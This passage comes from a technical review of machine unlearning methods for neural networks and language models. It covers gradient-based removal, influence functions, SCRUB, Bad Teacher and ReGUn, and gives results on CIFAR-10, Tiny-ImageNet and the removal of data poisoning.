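On three other benchmarks (WMDP, MUSE and WaterDrum), Recover-to-Forget removed 84% to 87% of the answers, while using the true full gradient removed 80% to 83%. Its reported memory use was 2,200 MB, compared with 14,500 MB for the full gradient. But the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 14,000 MB at two bytes per weight, so the lower figure probably excludes the model. The time per removal excludes training the decoder, which only needs to be done once.

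The estimated gradient surprisingly works better than the true one, probably because of the paraphrases. With plain LoRA gradients, using several wordings instead of one improved removal by 6.7 points, more than Recover-to-Forget's 4.6-point lead over the full gradient. A fair test would average the true gradient over the same paraphrases, but Liu and colleagues did not run one or report how close the decoder's output was to the true gradient. They also did not compare the result with a retrained model, so the experiments show that the method suppresses answers but not that it reproduces retraining.

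The decoder also has to work on a model that it was not trained on. Liu and colleagues prove that its average error on the target is at most the sum of its error on the proxy, a term for the difference between the two models' gradient distributions, and the average distance between their full gradients. The last term is hard to interpret when one model has 3 billion weights and the other 7 billion, and they do not explain how a gradient of one size becomes an update of the other. They did test different pairs of models on RWKU, with these removal rates:

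| Target | Llama 3.2 3B as proxy | Mistral 3B as proxy | GPT2-Medium as proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.5% | 84.9% | 81.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.0% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| GPT2-XL | 82.5% | 83.0% | 85.6% |

Unlearning worked best on each target model when the proxy came from the same family, and the target also kept the most of its other performance. But a poorly matched proxy did only slightly worse. With GPT2-Medium, a much older and smaller model, as the proxy, the method still removed 83.8% of Mistral 7B's answers, almost as many as the true gradient did. Either gradients transfer surprisingly well between unrelated models, or many different updates are enough to stop a model from giving a particular answer. Replacing the decoder's output with a random update of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

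## Why gradient-based removal fails in large neural networks

Most gradient-based methods assume that an example's loss gradient at the original weights shows what the example contributed. In the three-point example, C's gradient is large because a single weight cannot fit A, B and C at once. A large network often has enough weights to fit all its training data, and each example's gradient can then shrink to almost zero.

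### The vanishing-gradient theorem

Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, turn this problem into a theorem. Their argument has four steps:

1. The original model fits every training example exactly.
2. The loss on an example is at its lowest when the prediction equals the label.
3. A smooth loss has a gradient of zero at its lowest point, so every example, removed or retained, has a zero gradient at the original weights w*.
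4. The unlearning method computes its update from these gradients:

w_new = w* − P_R g_R(w*) + P_F g_F(w*) + noise

Here g_R and g_F are the loss gradients on the retain and forget sets, P_R and P_F are matrices that rescale them, and the noise averages to zero. P_F could be a learning rate or an inverse Hessian, so the formula covers single steps of gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and influence functions. When both gradients are zero, all of these methods return the original weights plus noise.

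A model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained without a penalty on large weights, shows the effect. The retained example has input (1, 0) and target 1, and the removed example has input (1, 1) and target 3. Training fits both exactly with weights (1, 2), so both gradients are zero and gradient ascent stays at (1, 2). Retraining from zero on the retained example alone gives (1, 0).

The theorem covers a single update. Repeating the update without noise changes nothing, because the weights never leave their starting point. Adding noise makes the later gradients nonzero, but in this example gradient ascent would push the prediction for the removed data point further in whichever direction the noise had moved it.

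### Whether the gradients are really zero

The first two premises hold for squared error if the model fits the data perfectly, but not for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the probability p of the correct label approaches 1, but never reaches its minimum. In a two-class model, an example's gradient is 1 − p times the gradient of its score. This factor is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.0001 when p is 0.9999.

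These small gradients still carry information, and Melamed and colleagues' proof that one ascent step can work on nearly orthogonal data depends on this. But it is hard to know how much to magnify each gradient. If the forget set contains one example with p = 0.99 and another with p = 0.9999, a single learning rate gives the first a hundred times as much influence on the update, although the second may have contributed just as much to the weights. When Melamed and colleagues extend their proof to several removed examples, they give each its own step size. They also varied the step size for a two-layer network trained on ten examples, and found that step sizes far from the correct one left the weights further from a valid solution for the retained data.

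Training often stops before the model fits every example, which also leaves non-zero gradients. A penalty on large weights has the same effect, because at the minimum the examples' gradients must cancel the penalty's gradient, and they cannot all be zero unless the weights are zero. The theorem therefore describes a limiting case. Real networks come close to it when they train for a long time with little regularisation. The gradients of the examples they fit best are then the hardest to use.

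### When removed and retained data overlap

Even when a gradient is large enough to use, it may point in the wrong direction. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) attributes many failures of gradient ascent to the statistical dependence between the forget set and the retain set.

The dependence is strongest when the forget set is a random sample, because the removed examples are then like new test examples for a retrained model. If the forget set has size n, the probability that the retrained model's accuracy on it differs from its test accuracy by at least ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). This bound is about 1.3% for 1,000 removed examples and a difference of five percentage points. A method that drives accuracy on the forget set far below test accuracy is therefore almost certainly moving away from the retrained model.

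Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also analyse logistic regression, with a simplified loss, when removed and retained examples share a feature. Suppose the feature is rarer among the removed examples than among the retained ones. Removal then increases the share of the data that has the feature, so retraining gives the feature more weight. Gradient ascent on the removed examples tends to reduce that weight instead, even when combined with ordinary training on the retained ones. For some sets of removed examples, even the first step moves the model away from the retrained one, so stopping early does not help and leaving the model unchanged would be better.

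Their tests on CIFAR-10 used KLoM, the comparison with 100 retrained models that Georgiev and colleagues introduced. Across several forget sets, most runs of gradient ascent either barely changed the model or ruined it, and also training on the retain set did not fix this. The images with the most influence on the model were the hardest to remove, and no run made any progress on them. With only ten random images to remove, some runs of gradient ascent looked successful. But finding those runs required choosing the learning rate and stopping time after seeing the KLoM scores, which an operator without retrained models could not compute.

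### Searching for the simplest model that fits the retain set

If the original model fits all the data exactly, it has the lowest possible loss on the retain set. It would then satisfy, unchanged, any definition of unlearning that requires only minimising that loss. Block and colleagues instead define the target as the simplest model that minimises the loss, measuring simplicity by the size of the weights or, in some of their proofs, by the number of active hidden units.

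In the two-weight example, every model of the form (1, w₂) fits the retained example, and the smallest is (1, 0). Retraining also gives (1, 0), because gradient descent from zero finds the smallest exact fit in linear regression. In a deep network, ordinary training may not find the simplest fit, so a method could meet this definition and still produce a model that differs from the retrained one.

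To find the simplest model, Block and colleagues use gradients of the model's outputs. By the chain rule, the loss gradient on an example is the prediction error times the output gradient. A perfect fit makes the error zero but leaves the output gradient intact. They look for a change Δ that makes the weights as small as possible without affecting the retained predictions:

minimise R(w* + Δ) + R̂(Δ), subject to ∇fᵢ(w*) · Δ = 0 for every retained example i

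R measures complexity. R̂ limits the size or direction of the change, because the constraint preserves predictions only approximately in a nonlinear model. In the two-weight example, the output gradient on the retained data is (1, 0), so only w₂ can change, and the smallest resulting weight vector is exactly (1, 0).

The method provably finds the simplest fit for linear models and, with a suitable R̂, for networks made only of linear layers. For networks with one nonlinear hidden layer, it is guaranteed only to fit the retained data with at most as many active hidden units as there are retained examples, and the result may not be the simplest such network.

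The practical version, MinNorm-OG, alternates between two steps. It first computes output gradients on a sample of retained examples and shrinks the part of the weights that is perpendicular to those gradients. It then takes an ordinary training step on the retained data to repair any damage. Neither step uses the removed examples, so the method may also discard knowledge supported only by retained examples outside the sample.

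In one test, Block and colleagues trained a small network on 50 points from a sine curve and five false points with a value of 1.5. They then removed the false points and measured the largest distance between the network's predictions and the sine curve. The table gives the median of 20 trials.

| Method | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 27.7 | 1,700 |
| Training on the retain set | 1.85 | 1.58 |
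| NegGrad+ | 1.81 | 2.29 |
| Training on the retain set with a weight penalty | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| MinNorm-OG | 1.07 | 0.84 |

MinNorm-OG did best, but a model that always predicts zero would score 1. The comparison also leaves out a network retrained on the 50 true points, which might also differ from the true curve between those points. The researchers chose each method's settings by how close its predictions came to the true curve, which an operator would not normally know.

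A second test, with a clearer target, used images of the digits 0 and 1 in two colours. Colour always matched the digit in the retain set, and the colours were swapped in the removed images. A retrained model would rely on colour alone because colour is easier to recognise than shape. With access to 1% of the retain set, the MinNorm-OG model classified every image by colour after five epochs in the median trial. NegGrad+ classified 90% of images by colour, and SCRUB, which trains the model to differ from its old outputs on the removed images, classified 80%. Gradient ascent stayed at 50%, no better than guessing.

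By ten epochs, however, NegGrad+ and SCRUB had also reached 100%, so MinNorm-OG's advantage in this test was speed. NegGrad+ uses only loss gradients, so these gradients had not vanished completely. In a third test, which required models to forget the colours of images, MinNorm-OG again did best, but every method lost accuracy on CIFAR-10. Block and colleagues leave theory for deep networks and experiments on larger models to future work.

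### What influence functions estimate in a deep network

When researchers apply influence functions to neural networks, they usually replace the Hessian with a Gauss-Newton matrix, which ignores the curvature of the network's outputs, and add damping to make the matrix invertible. The estimate then exists even if the loss is not convex, but it often disagrees with retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated what the estimate predicts instead.

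They found that it approximates the minimum of a different objective. For the removal of example k, and after multiplying by the number of examples, the objective is

Σ Dᵢ(fᵢ(w), fᵢ(w*)) − ℓₖ(w) + ½μ‖w − w*‖²

The sum covers all the training examples, including k, and μ is the damping. Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output a has moved from the old output b:

Dᵢ(a, b) = ℓᵢ(a) − ℓᵢ(b) − ℓᵢ′(b)(a − b)

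For squared error, this equals ½(a − b)². For cross-entropy, it is the KL divergence from the old prediction to the new one. The label cancels in both cases. Bae and colleagues use the name "proximal Bregman response function" for the model that minimises the objective. This model has a higher loss on the removed example, but its other predictions and its weights stay close to the old ones.

This is almost the objective that Khan and Swaroop use to remove an example with a K-prior. Apart from a constant, the sum is the prediction-matching term with every past input in memory, and the last term is a weight prior. Bae and colleagues likewise describe the sum as training on the old model's predictions instead of the labels. The two objectives differ in the strength of the weight prior, because a K-prior uses the strength of the original training penalty and damping adds to that penalty. In the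 three-point example, a damping of 1 moves the result from the retrained weight of 0.833 to 0.898.

Damping is one of three reasons Bae and colleagues give for most of the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining. Another is that a deep network has many minima. The influence estimate describes one near the original weights, while retraining from scratch may reach a different one. The third is that training often stops early. Continuing to train such a model without example k changes it mostly through the extra training, an effect they treat as a nuisance.

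When the original training stops early, the fair comparison for unlearning is a retrained model that also stops early. In the three-point example, when training stopped early at w = 1.2, removing C with a K-prior gave 0.733 instead of 0.833. If that training started at zero and took very small steps, retraining without C for the same number of steps gives 0.752, which is closer to 0.733. Ignoring the effect of further training is therefore an advantage in this simple case.

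Bae and colleagues tested their account by training five networks on 10% of the MNIST digits and removing 20 examples, one at a time. The table shows the correlation between the changes in test loss estimated by influence functions and the actual changes under three procedures.

| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Further training from the original weights | Minimising the objective |
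|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The influence estimates correlated strongly with the objective but barely with retraining. Correlations from 20 removals are imprecise, and removing one digit among about 6,000 may have a smaller effect than ordinary variation in training, so the first column alone doesn't prove that the method is at fault. But the contrast with the last column holds in all five networks. In logistic regression, where the minimum is unique, the estimates matched retraining well.

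*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies the same interpretation to language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) still relies on it. This interpretation helps explain why influence functions are better at finding important examples than at removing their effect. The objective preserves the old predictions on retained examples, even where the removed data had shaped those predictions. When Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the data, the error from using a single linear step rose sharply, as did the gap between the minimum near the original weights and the one that retraining reached.

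### Removing poisoned data

Data poisoning can be used to test whether unlearning works, because its effects are visible. An attacker plants harmful training examples, for instance to lower a model's accuracy or make it misclassify a particular image. If an operator finds these examples and removes their influence, the harm should disappear.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. Even with a relatively large amount of computation, the methods failed to remove the effects of three kinds of poisoning: attacks on overall performance, attacks on chosen targets and a new attack that uses Gaussian noise. They see some signs that unlearning could eventually remove these effects with less computation than retraining, but conclude that current methods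 offer little benefit over retraining, a conclusion they kept in their January 2026 revision. Block and colleagues suggest that such failures happen because gradient ascent teaches a model to get the removed examples wrong instead of forgetting them. A model can give the wrong answer on every poisoned example and still make the error that the attacker wanted.

Later tests are somewhat more favourable. In 2025, Li and colleagues assumed that the operator had identified all the poisoned images and found that success depended heavily on the attack and its setting. Against flipped labels on CIFAR-10, a method that pushes many weights to zero best balanced removing the poison with preserving accuracy. The PGU method failed to maintain test accuracy when the number of poisoned images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. These results qualify the finding of Pawelczyk and colleagues but do not overturn it,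 since flipped labels are only one kind of poisoning. Even for flipped labels, *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) found that no method it tested removed the damage completely.

An operator may find only some of the poisoned examples. Retraining is then no longer the right standard, because the undetected examples would poison the new model too. Schoepf and Foster's *Potion* (2024) presents a method that removes the attacker's trigger using only the known examples. Its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to trace one poisoned test example back to the training data responsible, which is closer to what these functions do well.

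### What the change in weights can reveal

Even successful removal can expose the removed data. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, show that for simple models, such as linear regression and linear classifiers on fixed features, someone who has the weights from before and after a deletion can sometimes reconstruct the removed example from the difference. This works because the difference depends mainly on the example's gradient, which in these models closely reflects the example.

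The attack works even when the operator retrains from scratch, so a more accurate unlearning method would not prevent it. A deletion request can therefore expose a person whose data were fairly safe before. On a linear model that predicted income, a standard membership inference attack with access to only one version of the model did little better than guessing. Bertran and colleagues suggest differential privacy as a protection.

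## Uniform outputs, random labels and untrained teachers as targets

An unlearning method that raises the loss on a removed example should stop at the loss the retrained model would have on that example, but the operator doesn't know this value. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing-targets problem. Training on the retain set alone doesn't solve it, because once a network fits the removed examples well, more training on other data hardly changes its predictions for them.

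The right stopping point also differs between examples, because retraining raises the loss mainly on those unlike the retained data. In *Challenging Forgets* (2024), which removes 1% of CIFAR-10, a retrained network misclassified 5.85% of a random forget set but none of a forget set chosen to be as hard as possible to unlearn. Any method that raises the error on the second set moves the model away from the retrained one. *FaLW* (2026) uses the term "over-forgetting" for going past an example's target.

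### SCRUB

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, introduced SCRUB, a widely used method that has this problem. The original model serves as a teacher, and the student starts as a copy of it. The student then learns to agree with the teacher on retained examples and to disagree on removed ones, by minimising

(α/N_R) Σ KL(p_old‖p_new) + (γ/N_R) Σ ℓ − (1/N_F) Σ KL(p_old‖p_new)

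The first two sums cover the N_R retained examples, and the last covers the N_F removed ones. ℓ is the ordinary training loss, and the operator chooses the weights α and γ. Minimising all the terms at once made the loss oscillate, so SCRUB alternates between passes over the forget set and the retain set, then finishes with extra passes over the retain set.

The last term rewards disagreement without limit. In the three-point example, subtracting ½(w − 9/7)² from the loss on A, B and the penalty moves the weight to 0.743, past the retrained weight of 0.833. If the subtracted term is multiplied by six, the objective has no minimum and the weight keeps falling.

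Georgiev and colleagues tracked this overshooting on CIFAR-10. For each image in a random sample, they fitted a bell curve to the outputs of retrained models and calculated how likely SCRUB's average output was under that curve. Different images reached a good match at different times, and for many of the removed images the match then got worse as SCRUB continued. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports similar instability in privacy. On one dataset, the attack's accuracy dropped to 50% as soon as SCRUB started, then gradually rose again.

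Kurmanji and colleagues propose rewinding as a remedy. The operator saves a checkpoint after every pass, then measures the final model's error on unseen examples from the same classes as the forget set. The operator then goes back to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to that value. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AdaProb* by removing 100 images of one class from a ResNet-18 classifier. A membership inference attack was right 78% of the time after SCRUB, 59% after SCRUB with rewinding and 54% after retraining. But rewinding matches only the average error, so the error can still be too high on some images and too low on others.

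### A fixed target in the three-point example

Training toward a chosen output gives each example a place to stop. Suppose the operator keeps the loss on A, B and the penalty, and adds half the squared distance between the prediction at C's input, which is w, and a target t:

½(w − 1)² + ½(2w − 2)² + ½w² + ½(w − t)²

The first three terms have the derivative 6w − 5, and the last has the derivative w − t. Setting their sum, 7w − 5 − t, to zero gives

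w = (5 + t)/7

| Target t | Source of the target | New weight | Distance from 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | C's true target | 9/7 = 1.286 | 0.452 |
| 9/7 | The original model's prediction | 44/49 = 0.898 | 0.065 |
| 5/6 | The retrained model's prediction | 5/6 = 0.833 | 0 |
| 0 | An untrained model with w = 0 | 5/7 = 0.714 | 0.119 |

The original model's prediction is a better target here than the untrained model's. It also gives exactly the same weight as the influence-function step, because for squared error the two objectives have the same derivative.

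The new weight differs from 5/6 by (t − 5/6)/7, a seventh of the target's error, because the retained data and the penalty supply six of the seven units of curvature. If the target term counts eight times as much, t = 0 gives a weight of 0.357, which is farther from 5/6 than the original weight was. The choice of target can matter much more in a large network, which often has enough spare weights to match a target on the removed examples without changing its outputs on the retained ones.

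### Random labels and uniform outputs

One of the simplest targets is a random label. The operator gives each removed example a label drawn at random and trains on it with ordinary cross-entropy. If each of the K classes is equally likely and the operator draws a new label at every step, the average loss for an output distribution p is

−(1/K) Σ log p(k) = KL(U‖p) + log K

where U is the uniform distribution. Random labels therefore push the model toward uniform outputs on average, although with a single fixed label per example the network can simply memorise a wrong answer. *Machine Unlearning via Null Space Calibration* (2024) goes further and always assigns a label that differs from the true one. It treats error on the removed examples as a measure of forgetting, which makes zero the ideal probability for the correct class.

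Other methods use the uniform distribution directly. *Certifying the Right to Be Forgotten* (2025) argues that true forgetting requires maximum uncertainty, so the model should give every class the same probability. Its loss combines the entropy of the output with the KL divergence from uniform. These terms are redundant, since with C classes KL(P‖U) equals log C minus the entropy of P.

Zhao and colleagues also start from uniform targets, which they call pseudo-probabilities, but acknowledge that an attacker could easily detect such an artificial pattern. They therefore adjust the targets before training. If f is the original model's output on an example and g is the new target, they minimise

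Σ KL(g‖f) over the forget set + λ Σ KL(g‖f) over the retain set

while holding the total probability of each class, summed over all examples, at its starting value. Then they train the model toward the adjusted targets. The adjustment is meant to make the removed examples look natural again by bringing their targets closer to the original outputs. But at λ = 1, their default, the objective treats removed and retained examples alike. At its exact minimum, two images with the same original output get the same target even if only one of them is to be removed, so the stated objective alone doesn't explain the forgetting they measured.

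In the test with 100 removed images, this time on a small convolutional network, their model misclassified 25.4% of the removed images, close to the retrained model's 26.7%. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10, however, its output probabilities on the removed images were far from the retrained model's. The KL divergence was 7.89, about the same as SCRUB's 7.79, compared with 0.18 on test images.

### Untrained teachers

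Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, take the target from a network with random weights. Their method, usually known as Bad Teacher, has two teachers. On retained examples the student copies the original model, and on removed examples it copies the untrained one:

KL(original‖student) on retained examples, KL(untrained‖student) on removed examples

The student starts as a copy of the original model and trains for one pass on the whole forget set and 30% of the retain set. This took about a seventieth as long as retraining. The untrained network contributes little beyond near-uniform noise, and a generator that gave every class the same probability plus some random variation worked about as well.

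Chundawat and colleagues chose this target to avoid making the model consistently wrong on the removed data. They warn that such errors would reveal a deliberate erasure, and compare this to the Streisand effect, where an attempt to hide information draws attention to it. On a dataset of epileptic seizures, Bad Teacher avoided the problem better than random labels. After 50 random examples were removed, the retrained model classified 70% of them correctly, Bad Teacher 74% and a model trained on random labels only 30%. *Boundary Unlearning* (2023) likewise finds that random labels leave the outputs on removed data much more uncertain than a retrained model's, and suggests that this could expose the forget set.

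A partly trained teacher is a compromise between an untrained teacher and a fully retrained model. Chundawat and colleagues trained one for a single pass over half of the retain set. With this teacher, divergence from the retrained model's outputs fell from 0.04 to 0.02 for one removed category but rose from 0.04 to 0.08 for another. Dolgova and Stich found that the longer their teacher trained, the closer its accuracy on the forget set came to the retrained model's, though the final unlearned model changed little.

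### Third-party data and gap alignment

The target can also come from the model's behaviour on other data. Mirlach and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues that makes the model's outputs on removed examples resemble its outputs on generic third-party data, which is sometimes just noise. Mirlach and colleagues object that the method ignores the class of the removed example.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *KGA*, drop the fixed target and match a difference between models instead. They took the idea from K-priors, which in their view cannot recover gradients accurately in deep networks. Their method needs extra data that the original model never saw, and two more models: F, trained on the forget set, and N, trained on the extra data. For a removed example x and an extra example z, the loss is

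| KL(new(x)‖F(x)) − KL(original(z)‖N(z)) |

The second divergence compares a model that was not trained on z with one that was. If the new model responds to x as it would to unseen data, its divergence from F should be about as large. A second term keeps the outputs on retained examples close to the original model's, and training stops once the gap between the two divergences falls to a chosen fraction of its starting value.

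KGA came close to retraining on average. On a dataset of contract clauses, the retrained model had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 95.5 on the removed examples, compared with 96.4 for KGA and 17.1 for Bad Teacher. But a single number can't determine an output distribution, and the same gap may not suit every example. Wang and colleagues sorted the training sentences of a German–English translation model into five groups by how well the model translated them, and removed 100 from each group in turn. Retraining made the translations of removed sentences worse, but KGA improved them in the two groups that the original model had translated worst, because it pushed easy and hard sentences toward the same typical level.

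### How a retrained model treats removed examples

Using random labels, uniform outputs or untrained teachers as targets assumes that a model should be uncertain about an example it hasn't seen. This is usually false for randomly chosen images. In experiments by Mirlach and colleagues, the retrained model correctly classified about 94% of the removed CIFAR-10 images when the forget set was 1% or 10% of the data, and 91% when it was half. A uniform output gives the correct class a probability of 10%.

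Removing all images of one kind can make the assumption more accurate, depending on what remains. Chundawat and colleagues grouped the CIFAR-100 classes into 20 broader ones and removed one original class at a time, such as babies from "people". The attack columns give the probability that a membership inference attack labelled a removed image as training data.

| Removed class | Accuracy, retrained | Accuracy, Bad Teacher | Attack, retrained | Attack, Bad Teacher |
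|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 3% | 2% | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Mushroom | 4% | 1% | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Lamp | 14% | 5% | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Baby | 82% | 77% | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Sea | 83% | 84% | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The retrained model still classified most babies as people, but it had nothing from which to learn that a rocket is a vehicle. Bad Teacher matched these accuracies fairly well. Its attack results were much lower than the retrained model's. Chundawat and colleagues count this as a success, but it means that Bad Teacher's outputs on the removed images were unlike those of a model never trained on them. Their measure of randomness, which is 1 when a model's outputs are the same as the untrained teacher's, also shows a difference. For rockets it was 0.87 before unlearning, 0.93 after retraining and 0.99 after Bad Teacher, so Bad Teacher overshot, raising it about twice as much as retraining did.

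Even when retraining removes a piece of knowledge, the model may have another sensible answer. After Wang and colleagues removed every sentence containing "sister" from the translation data, the retrained model translated the German *Schwester* as "nurse", the word's other meaning.

### Attack scores below chance

Mirlach and colleagues retested Bad Teacher in 2026 with Swin-T, an image transformer, on the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. They used RMIA, which compares the model's probability for the correct label with the average probability given by models that never saw the image.

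| Share removed | AUC, original | AUC, retrained | AUC, Bad Teacher | Forget accuracy, retrained | Forget accuracy, Bad Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87.8% | 49.8% | 25.0% | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| 10% | 86.4% | 50.3% | 28.2% | 59.5% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 79.7% | 50.3% | 38.5% | 48.3% | 60.6% |

An attacker can raise an AUC of 25% to 75% by treating low scores as the sign of removal. Bad Teacher made the model so unsure about the removed images that low confidence identifies them, much as high confidence did before.

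Forget accuracy does not measure this, because a model can still classify an image correctly after losing nearly all its confidence in the answer. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.05 and the other 199 classes share the rest equally, each gets less than 0.005, so the classification is still correct.

Bad Teacher doesn't always overshoot this badly. On CIFAR-10, Mirlach and colleagues measured AUCs between 49% and 52%, close to those from retraining. But with 1% of the data removed, the model still classified 99.6% of the removed images correctly, compared with 94.2% for the retrained model. *RULER* (2026) reports that a variant with only the untrained teacher passed output-based tests on tabular data. But with 1% of the records removed, this variant pushed the removed records further from the retained ones than four other methods did.

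An attacker also doesn't need to know in advance whether the model will have unusually high or low confidence on removed examples. Zhao and colleagues used an attack that trains a classifier on the model's losses for removed and unseen examples, so it can learn either pattern. When they removed 100 images of one class from the small convolutional network, this attack was right 71% of the time on the original model, 49% after retraining and 78% after Bad Teacher.

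## Targets taken from data the model never saw

A model that had never trained on a removed image would respond to it much as it responds to other new images. An operator who set some data aside before training can therefore use the model's response to that data as the target for removed images. Mirlach and colleagues propose this method, Reference-Guided Unlearning (ReGUn), for image classifiers.

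### How ReGUn builds a target

ReGUn needs a held-out set, which consists of labelled images from the same source as the training data that the original model never trained on. The original model serves as a frozen teacher, and the student starts as a copy of it. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of removed images and a batch of retained ones.
2. Draw held-out images, with the same number from each class as in the removed batch.
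3. Average the teacher's output distributions on the held-out images. The average, q, is the reference distribution for every image in the removed batch.
4. Update the student to reduce

λ_F · mean KL(q‖p_new(x)) + λ_R · mean cross-entropy

Here p_new(x) is the student's output on a removed image x, and the cross-entropy is the ordinary training loss on the retained batch. The operator chooses the weights λ_F and λ_R. The only significant extra work compared with NegGrad+ is running the teacher on the held-out images, which the operator can do once in advance.

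Suppose a classifier has three classes and the removed batch contains two cats, a dog and a ship. ReGUn then draws the same number of each from the held-out set. The table gives invented probabilities for cat, dog and ship, in that order. The last column shows what a retrained model, which ReGUn does not have, might output on the same images.

| Held-out image | Original model | Retrained model |
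|---|---|---|
| First cat | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.84, 0.13, 0.03 |
| Second cat | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.68, 0.28, 0.04 |
| Dog | 0.20, 0.75, 0.05 | 0.17, 0.79, 0.04 |
| Ship | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.95 |
| Average | 0.43, 0.30, 0.27 | 0.43, 0.305, 0.265 |

All four removed images get the target (0.43, 0.30, 0.27) for cat, dog and ship. If the student currently gives the removed ship image probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, the KL term pushes its ship score down and its cat and dog scores up. The size of each push is the difference between the current probability and the target, which is 0.71 for ship, 0.42 for cat and 0.29 for dog.

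### What a shared target cannot express

The target describes the batch correctly on average but does not fit any individual image in it. A model that had perfectly forgotten the four images might produce the same outputs for them as for the four held-out images, and its average KL divergence from q would then be 0.84. A model that output q for every image in the batch would have a divergence of zero, even though it could not distinguish a cat from a ship.

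Larger batches bring the target closer to uniform. Mirlach and colleagues use batches of 128 and mostly remove images at random from datasets with equally many images per class. A removed CIFAR-10 image then shares its batch with about 13 others of its own class and 114 from the other nine. Averaged over many batches, the target gives the image's correct class a probability of about 11% and each other class about 10%. On the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, the correct class gets about 1% and each other class about 0.5%. Over a whole run, the KL term therefore pulls the model's prediction for each removed image toward nearly the same uncertainty as an untrained teacher would. Mirlach and colleagues distinguish their target from a uniform one, and it does differ in any single batch.

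The retain term prevents this. A network that still has to recognise retained cats will usually recognise removed cats too, because it uses the same features for both. The final output on a removed image is therefore a compromise between the two terms, and depends on their weights, the learning rate and the length of training.

A shared target also treats easy and hard images alike. If a retrained model would give one removed cat image a probability of 0.99 and another only 0.30, ReGUn cannot represent the difference. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises current methods more generally for applying one strategy to every example, although models memorise some examples much more strongly than others.

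### Results on randomly chosen images

Mirlach and colleagues compared ReGUn with nine other methods in two main settings. They used ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, and Swin-T, which has 28 million weights, on Tiny-ImageNet. The held-out sets contained 4,500 and 9,000 images, respectively. The table gives averages over three runs, in percent except for the gaps, which are in percentage points. The retrained models' membership-inference AUCs, measured with RMIA, were all between 49.8% and 50.3%.

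| Data and share removed | Test accuracy, retrained | Test accuracy, ReGUn | Forget accuracy, retrained | Forget accuracy, ReGUn | AUC, ReGUn | Average gap, ReGUn | Smallest gap of another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 94.3 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 95.3 | 48.9 | 1.21 | 1.64 (SalUn) |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 93.8 | 90.6 | 94.3 | 96.7 | 51.0 | 2.00 | 1.46 (AMUN) |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 90.3 | 90.1 | 90.9 | 93.4 | 52.1 | 1.48 | 1.77 (LUR) |
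| Tiny-ImageNet, 1% | 60.9 | 52.3 | 61.5 | 52.9 | 45.1 | 5.82 | 3.73 (SalUn) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10% | 59.3 | 52.7 | 59.5 | 63.3 | 49.9 | 3.05 | 5.93 (AMUN) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 50% | 48.0 | 45.6 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 47.9 | 1.37 | 3.32 (LUR) |

SalUn trains on random labels but changes only the half of the weights that most affect the loss on the removed images. AMUN trains on copies of the removed images, altered slightly so that the original model misclassifies them. LUR is designed to keep the forgetting and retaining gradients from conflicting.

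ReGUn had the smallest average gap in four of these six cases. Mirlach and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where ReGUn had the smallest gap in five of six cases. LUR had the smallest in the other, when they removed 10% of CIFAR-100. Some of these differences are too small to mean much. With half of Tiny-ImageNet removed, for example, the ResNet's gap was 5.01 after ReGUn and 5.11 after NegGrad+, while ReGUn's gap had a standard deviation of 2.51 across runs.

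The ranking also depends on the attack and on which measures the gap includes. When Mirlach and colleagues replaced RMIA with a simpler attack based only on the loss, ReGUn no longer had the smallest gap for any of the three shares of CIFAR-10 removed. When the gap includes only test accuracy and the RMIA result, Bad Teacher had a smaller gap than ReGUn on CIFAR-10 with 1% removed (1.11 against 1.99).

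### The loss of test accuracy

The largest drop in accuracy is in the fourth row of the table. With 1% of Tiny-ImageNet (900 images) removed, ReGUn classified 52.3% of new images correctly, nearly nine points below the original model's 61.2%. The retrained model classified 60.9% correctly.

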